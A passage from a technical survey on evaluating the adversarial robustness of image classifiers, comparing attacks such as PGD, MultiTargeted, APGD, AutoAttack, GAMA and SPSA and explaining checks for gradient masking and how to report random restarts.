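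On MNIST the order was reversed, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the network's less linear behaviour. They tested this explanation on two more adversarially trained MNIST networks. On one of similar size, ordinary PGD was again stronger, leaving 91.98% accuracy against MultiTargeted's 92.96%. On a smaller, more linear one, MultiTargeted was stronger, leaving 73.56% against 74.13%. With nine times as many restarts on the larger network, MultiTargeted reached 92.05%, so its weakness there came mainly from having too few starts for each target. The pattern fits the explanation, though three networks are a small sample.

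Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar split on many more networks. They compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted random restarts. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points, but on only two of nine for MNIST. The targeted attack had almost twice the budget, so its poor results on MNIST are stronger evidence about targeting than its better results elsewhere.

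### How much the choice of attack can change the result

Qin and colleagues also ran a multi-targeted attack with Adam, which is stronger than the two attacks compared earlier (20 sign steps, and Adam with 20 restarts). The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ for four networks with the same architecture. Two use the ReLU activation function and two use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

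| Training | 20 sign steps | Adam, 20 restarts | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 56.32% | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| TRADES, ReLU | 53.38% | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| Adversarial training, softplus | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearity, softplus | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training loses 9.4 points between the weakest attack, sign steps, and the strongest, the multi-targeted attack, while TRADES with ReLU loses 2.5. Adversarial training therefore goes from 2.9 points ahead to 4.0 points behind. It is still wrongly ahead under the attack with 20 random restarts.

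The multi-targeted attack also used more computation. Croce and Hein count it as 180 restarts of 200 steps, nine times the budget of the attack with 20 restarts, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the last drop came from the change of loss. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, adding ordinary restarts stopped improving the attack, which suggests that most of the drop came from the new loss.

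Qin and colleagues suggest that the large drop for adversarial training may reflect some gradient obfuscation. That is possible, but in the linear example above, the margin loss leads to the wrong class without any masking.

### APGD and AutoAttack

The attacks so far leave the evaluator to choose a step size. Croce and Hein wanted an attack that needs no tuning, and their *Auto-PGD* (APGD) sets the step size from its own progress. It begins with a step $s$ of $2\epsilon$, which crosses the whole ball, and adds momentum to the sign step:

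$$u = \Pi\big(\delta_t + s \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_t, y))\big), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + 0.75\,(u - \delta_t) + 0.25\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})\big).$$

APGD can halve its step size at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. This resembles the Adam schedule described earlier, except that the step size falls only when progress slows.

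Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Its average gain over the most reliable fixed setting was between 0.8 and 1.9 points. APGD did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. APGD halves its step size as it runs, which is a disadvantage if small steps only follow misleading local slopes.

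A better step size can't correct a badly chosen loss, so *AutoAttack* combines APGD with other attacks. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

| Component | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss without a target class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | Aims at one wrong class per run | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | 9 runs of 100 steps |
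| Square | Searches at random, using only the network's outputs | 5,000 queries |

The targeted DLR loss combines the idea behind MultiTargeted with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. With $\pi$ again ordering the logits from highest to lowest, it is

$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2} .$$

AutoAttack's gradient attacks start at random points, but each run uses a different combination of method, loss and target, so none of the budget goes to repeating the same search. AutoAttack needs a classification task with at least four classes.

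AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on all but one of 49 deterministic networks. The exception was the local-linearity network of Qin and colleagues, whose multi-targeted evaluation gave 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%. AutoAttack's result was lower by more than 10 percentage points on 13 networks and by more than 30 on eight. These gaps combine the effects of better losses, better step sizes and weak original tests, so they don't measure how much AutoAttack improves on a well-run PGD attack.

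The results for individual components show why variety matters. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted DLR loss. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but 20.44% under Square. Square was the strongest component on all nine MNIST networks.

Square, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.56% with at most 5,000 evaluations per image. That is lower than tuned PGD reached with 50 restarts, and only 0.35 points above the result Gowal and colleagues got with up to 1.8 million steps per image. On a network where restarts help a lot, a search that ignores gradients can therefore get most of the same benefit with much less computation.

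For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes. On the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, this reduced accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They averaged accuracy over five runs, so chance errors can't explain the drop the way they might in the restart test described earlier.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. A random ensemble of networks with the denoising front end described in the last section shows why, since it resisted both the gradient attacks and Square.

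### Guided losses and random step sizes

A single run can also replace several restarts if its early steps are better directed. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, added a temporary term to the margin loss. Their attack, GAMA, uses the vector of class probabilities $p$ instead of logits:

$$L = \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\big\|p(x+\delta) - p(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

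The last term rewards any large change in the probabilities, whichever class the change favours. This term also smoothed the loss surface of a network trained on FGSM. The weight $\lambda$ falls to zero during the attack, so the final steps maximise the ordinary margin.

This term helps GAMA from the first step only if the attack starts away from the original image, because at $\delta = 0$ the two probability vectors are equal and the gradient of their squared distance is zero. Sriramanan and colleagues start at a random corner of the ball, with every pixel changed by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, because they expect more reliable gradients farther from the image.

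On ten CIFAR-10 defences, all robustly trained networks, one 100-step run of GAMA gave accuracy 0.8 to 2.8 points lower than five restarts of APGD with the untargeted DLR loss. Running GAMA from five random starts lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.4 points. On an extremely confident network, GAMA could have the same problem as cross-entropy, because the gradient of a softmax probability also vanishes when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

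Another approach is to randomize the steps. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each pixel's sign step by a fresh random number at every iteration. The average step size is the same as in ordinary PGD, but it varies between pixels, which makes the attack less likely to cycle. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% in a 20-step attack, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% in a 100-step attack. Ordinary PGD with ten restarts of 20 steps reached 45.21%, using twice the computation of a 100-step run. Most of the saving in computation on CIFAR-10 therefore came from replacing the restarts with one longer run. On MNIST, the random steps still lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a 500-step attack.

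### What evaluators use now

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes AutoAttack, usually run through RobustBench, as the accepted first test for a new defence. Researchers can then add *adaptive attacks*, designed around the particular defence's weaknesses. This approach is probably still standard in 2026. Boytsov and colleagues used AutoAttack in 2024, and in 2025 Mahmood and colleagues used APGD, while Doldo and colleagues took their test networks from RobustBench.

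Several attacks have improved on AutoAttack's components. Adaptive AutoAttack starts with ODI, then chooses its logit directions from perturbations that have already caused misclassifications. Auto Conjugate Gradient replaces APGD's update with one that uses more information from earlier gradients, and it outperformed APGD on many robust networks.

Antoniou and colleagues made a simpler change by switching losses within a single run. Their attack uses cross-entropy for a third of its 100 steps, the margin loss for another third and the DLR loss for the rest. In the main comparison, it started from the original image and used fixed sign steps of $\epsilon/4$. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy 0.5 to 2.1 points further than the best of the three losses did alone. It also beat single untargeted runs of APGD and FAB on every network, although those attacks started from random points.

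They then gave the attack GAMA's step-size schedule. Using five restarts instead of a single run lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 points on any of the 15 networks. The four extra runs therefore added much less than switching the loss had, though by then the attack had fewer breakable images left to find. With the same schedule and a single run, the alternating attack and GAMA were within 0.2 points of each other on 14 networks and 1.1 points apart on the other. For robustly trained networks like these, using more than one loss usually matters more than which of the strongest recent attacks the evaluator chooses.

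## How can an evaluator tell that the attack has been misled?

No check can rule out gradient masking, but several that need little computation can reveal it. Most of them compare PGD with an attack that should be weaker. If the weaker attack succeeds on images where PGD failed, PGD has missed adversarial examples. Many papers instead rely only on whether PGD improves with more computation.

### Why a flat curve is not enough

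In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) propose a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier epochs. To check for masking, they attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks at $\epsilon = 8/255$, first with increasing numbers of steps and then with increasing numbers of restarts.

| Steps, one start | Robust accuracy | Restarts of 40 steps | Robust accuracy |
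|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 1 | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% | 5 | 51.94% |
| 500 | 52.10% | 10 | 51.86% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | 20 | 51.82% |

Since accuracy hardly fell, they conclude that the attack is close to its full strength and that obfuscated gradients are not holding it back.

The second half of that conclusion does not follow from these numbers, because a badly masked model can give the same curve. With JPEG compression, for example, the gradient is zero, so a thousand steps give the same accuracy as 40, and restarts barely change it. Differentiable models can behave this way too. The networks with the denoising front end lost little accuracy under PGD with five restarts, but BPDA broke them completely.

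The formula for restarts shows how little a flat curve can exclude. Let $p_i$ again be the probability that one run breaks image $i$. Going from 10 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 0.04 points. At most about 0.5% of the images can therefore have had a $p_i$ between 1% and 20%, because at least 8% of such images would on average survive ten runs but not twenty. Much smaller values of $p_i$ remain possible. If 40% of all test images had $p_i = 0.0001$, the expected drop would be

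$$0.4\,\big(0.9999^{10} - 0.9999^{20}\big) \approx 0.0004,$$

which is also 0.04 points. With enough restarts, accuracy would then fall to about 12%.

A flat curve shows that the attack has converged, so moderately more computation would gain little with the same loss, step size and way of choosing starts. This is worth checking, because a curve that is still falling proves that the shorter attack missed adversarial examples. But we would expect a flat curve from both a robust network and a thoroughly masked one, so it does little to tell them apart. Masking is also common enough to take seriously. Carlini and colleagues write that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong, largely because defences are hard to evaluate.

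Mahdi and colleagues are probably right that their network has no serious masking, but the better evidence is their use of AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack. AutoAttack also found adversarial examples that PGD missed. Their main CIFAR-10 network had 52.97% accuracy under 40-step PGD with five restarts, 50.89% under PGD with the margin loss, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore lowered accuracy 3.2 points further than PGD with five restarts, while 19 extra restarts lowered it by only 0.4 points on the network in the table (which had trained for 50 epochs instead of 70). They also kept the training snapshot with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on the test set, which slightly favours snapshots on which PGD performs poorly.

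### Comparing PGD with other attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking and warn that these may not cover every case. Two of them concern the size of the perturbation. With $\epsilon = 1$ on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can still turn every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all these grey images the same label, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally sized classes is at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD stays above 10% at this $\epsilon$, the attack is missing perturbations that must exist.

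The attack needs enough steps for this test to be fair. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) describes the test as a search with unlimited range and many iterations. With steps of 2/255, a black pixel needs 128 steps to become white, so a ten-step attack could fail even if the gradients were perfect.

Accuracy should also never rise as $\epsilon$ grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The voting-machine network whose accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.4% failed this test. Passing is weaker evidence that the attack works at the usual budget of 8/255, because many evaluators set the step size to a fixed fraction of $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ from 8/255 to 1 then makes each step about 32 times as long, and such steps can jump over local maxima that trap the attack at 8/255.

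PGD should also beat FGSM, since it can correct its direction after each step. If FGSM breaks more images, PGD has probably stopped at a poor local maximum. This comparison can't detect masking that defeats both attacks. When the gradient is zero, for example, both leave the clean accuracy unchanged. Some evaluations never make the comparison. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that drops neurons at random, used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random passes at each step of an iterative attack and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

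If random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, that is strong evidence of masking, because random sampling is such a poor way to search. For the same reason, finding none is almost no evidence against masking. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying $10^5$ or more points in the ball. On a linear loss with 3,072 equally influential pixels, the best of 100,000 uniform draws typically achieves less than 5% of the largest possible increase in loss. Sampling only the corners of the ball raises this to about 8% with no extra computation.

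Adversarial examples made on another model should not do better than PGD on the model itself, because an attacker with full access could use them too. The original results for thermometer encoding contained evidence of masking. The iterative white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left 67%. That 13-point gap understated the problem, since BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

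Transfer attacks can also expose masking that other checks miss, as they did for the randomised ensembles with denoisers that resisted AutoAttack. But Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with no robustness can have anything from zero to its full clean accuracy against transferred examples, depending on how similar it is to the model used to generate them. The denoising defence that they broke completely with PGD would have passed this check.

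### PGD against SPSA on an adversarially trained network

An attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so a gradient-free attack should not break images that survive PGD. Uesato and colleagues made this comparison on a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 8 out of 255. They had no particular reason to suspect masking, but a network can learn to mask its gradients during training. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so very fine ripples in the loss should mislead it less than they mislead PGD.

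On 1,000 test images, PGD left 47% accuracy and SPSA left 51%. SPSA broke only two images (0.2%) that PGD did not, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 0.02% to 0.7%. Uesato and colleagues also compared the two attacks' final margins on each image and found them similar in almost every case.

This is good evidence against the kind of masking that SPSA can get around. If fine ripples in the loss had been stopping PGD, SPSA should have succeeded on many of the images where PGD failed.

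The overlap gives a reliable estimate of how many images both attacks missed only if the attacks fail independently, and they probably do not. SPSA fooled the network on about 92% of the images on which PGD did (counting images that the network gets wrong without an attack). If SPSA were equally good at finding the images PGD missed, the 0.2% it found would be nearly all of them. But both attacks climb the same margin loss from random points in the same ball, so an image whose margin loss has many poor local maxima is likely to be hard for both.

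Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive". They don't explain why, but they had tested only one network, and SPSA was the weaker of the two attacks overall, so its failure to find more was a fairly mild test. Later measurements support their caution. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had similar training, a 20-step PGD attack left 47.04% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 44.05%. Two attacks can therefore agree on a figure near 47% even though a better choice of target class and a longer search would lower it by three points.

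### Signs in the attack's own path

An evaluator can also find problems without running a second attack, by recording each run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures caused by the loss landscape, such as obfuscated gradients, from failures in how the attack optimises, and gives indicators and remedies for both. One indicator detects the mistake of keeping only the last point of a run. It equals 1 when that point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, and 0 otherwise.

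The paper found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack had a related problem, because it returned the original image whenever it failed. This doesn't affect the accuracy of the network under attack. But if the evaluator tests the returned images on a second network, the failed ones contain no perturbation, so transfer looks weaker than it is.

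A value of 0 on every image shows only that the attack kept the adversarial examples it found. The same record can show other problems, such as a gradient of exactly zero at the first step, a loss still rising at the last step, or a final loss lower than the starting loss.

A loss that rises smoothly during the attack is harder to interpret. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) records 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the other at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish levels of robustness.

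The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the loss curves come from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the accuracies from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.2$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the two networks had 72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy, so their similar loss curves are unsurprising.

Durgule favours counting the steps until the first misclassification. But at $\epsilon = 0.1$, roughly 85% and 89% of the images that the two networks classify correctly survive the whole attack, so most images are never misclassified and give no count. Surviving 20 steps also doesn't show whether the network is robust or the gradient is useless.

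The gradient measurements are more informative because they use the same budget for both networks. At the first PGD step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network may be robust despite its rapidly changing gradients, or PGD may be missing adversarial examples on it. A gradient-free attack could help decide between these explanations, but the study measured robustness only with PGD from three random starts.

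### Making the checks a condition

A paper can commit itself to making no robustness claim unless its model passes a set of checks. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, did this for a small simulated quantum classifier that looks for false data in generated power-grid measurements. The attack changes ten coefficients by up to $\epsilon$ each. They required four results at $\epsilon = 0.15$, and a failure of any one blocked the claim for that version of the model:

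- PGD with a budget of 3, twenty times the normal one, fools the classifier.
- SPSA does not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The reported loss never falls as the budget grows.
- PGD reaches a higher loss than a random perturbation.

All 50 combinations of five model versions and ten random seeds passed. The rule is good, but the tests supporting it were weak because each combination was checked on only one example. If masking affected a fifth of all examples, a test on one random example would miss it 80% of the time, while a test on 30 would miss it about 0.1% of the time.

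The third check could not fail, because the attack kept the strongest perturbation from any smaller budget. When Friedewald and colleagues looked at each PGD run separately, without this carry-over, the loss fell at some larger budget in 5 of 40 distinct cases. PGD started from zero and had no restarts, so it could have got stuck in these cases.

In the comparison with SPSA, PGD supplied 3,198 of the 3,200 most damaging perturbations across all examples and budgets, but SPSA may have been too weak to provide a useful check. It took only ten steps, with step $t$ having size $0.02/t^{0.602}$. If each coefficient moves by that distance, the steps add up to about 0.089, and SPSA starting from zero could not reach the edge of the permitted set at $\epsilon = 0.15$. PGD's ten steps added up to $2.5\epsilon$. A weak comparison attack can make any PGD result look sound, so evaluators need to tune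 that attack as well. Friedewald and colleagues say that passing their checks is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

### Bracketing the true accuracy

All of these checks can reveal masking, but none can prove that the remaining images are safe. Verification can, when the network is small enough. *Exact verification* either finds an adversarial example in the ball or proves that there is none. *Certified lower bounds* are cheaper and leave some images undecided. Together with an attack, either method brackets the true figure:

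$$\text{share proved robust} \;\le\; \text{true robust share} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under attack}.$$

To get a certified bound, the evaluator replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one in which the attacker has more freedom. If even this stronger attacker can't make the margin positive, the image is safe. Suppose one pixel's perturbation $d$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and the margin loss is

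$$L(d) = \max(d, 0) + \max(-d, 0) - 1.5 .$$

Only one of the first two terms can be positive at a time, so the true maximum is $-0.5$ and the image is robust. A simple relaxation lets those two terms vary independently between 0 and 1, which gives a maximum of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so it can't certify the image. In a deep network, this slack can grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless. Uesato and colleagues describe training methods that counter this by keeping the relaxed problem close to the original.

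The width of the bracket limits how much masking there can be. On the small MNIST network that Wong and colleagues verified, the bracket was about 0.7 points wide. Uesato and colleagues also cite Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill, who found PGD near-optimal on small networks. Testing an attack on a small verified network is a good way to find mistakes in the attack's code, but success there doesn't show that the attack will work on a large network with different gradients.

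### What to report about the starts

Readers can repeat these checks themselves if the evaluators release their code and trained model. Only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had complete source code available at the time. Whether or not the code is public, an evaluation that relies on random starts should report:

- how it draws the starting perturbations, such as uniformly from the ball, from its corners or with ODI;
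- the number of restarts, the steps in each and the step-size schedule, so that readers can check whether a pixel can cross the ball;
- robust accuracy after 1, 10 and 100 restarts on the same images, and how many images it used;
- the result of one run from the original image with otherwise identical settings;
- how it combines runs and attacks, which should mean taking the worst result for each image before averaging over images;
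- how many images a gradient-free or transfer attack broke after every PGD restart had failed.
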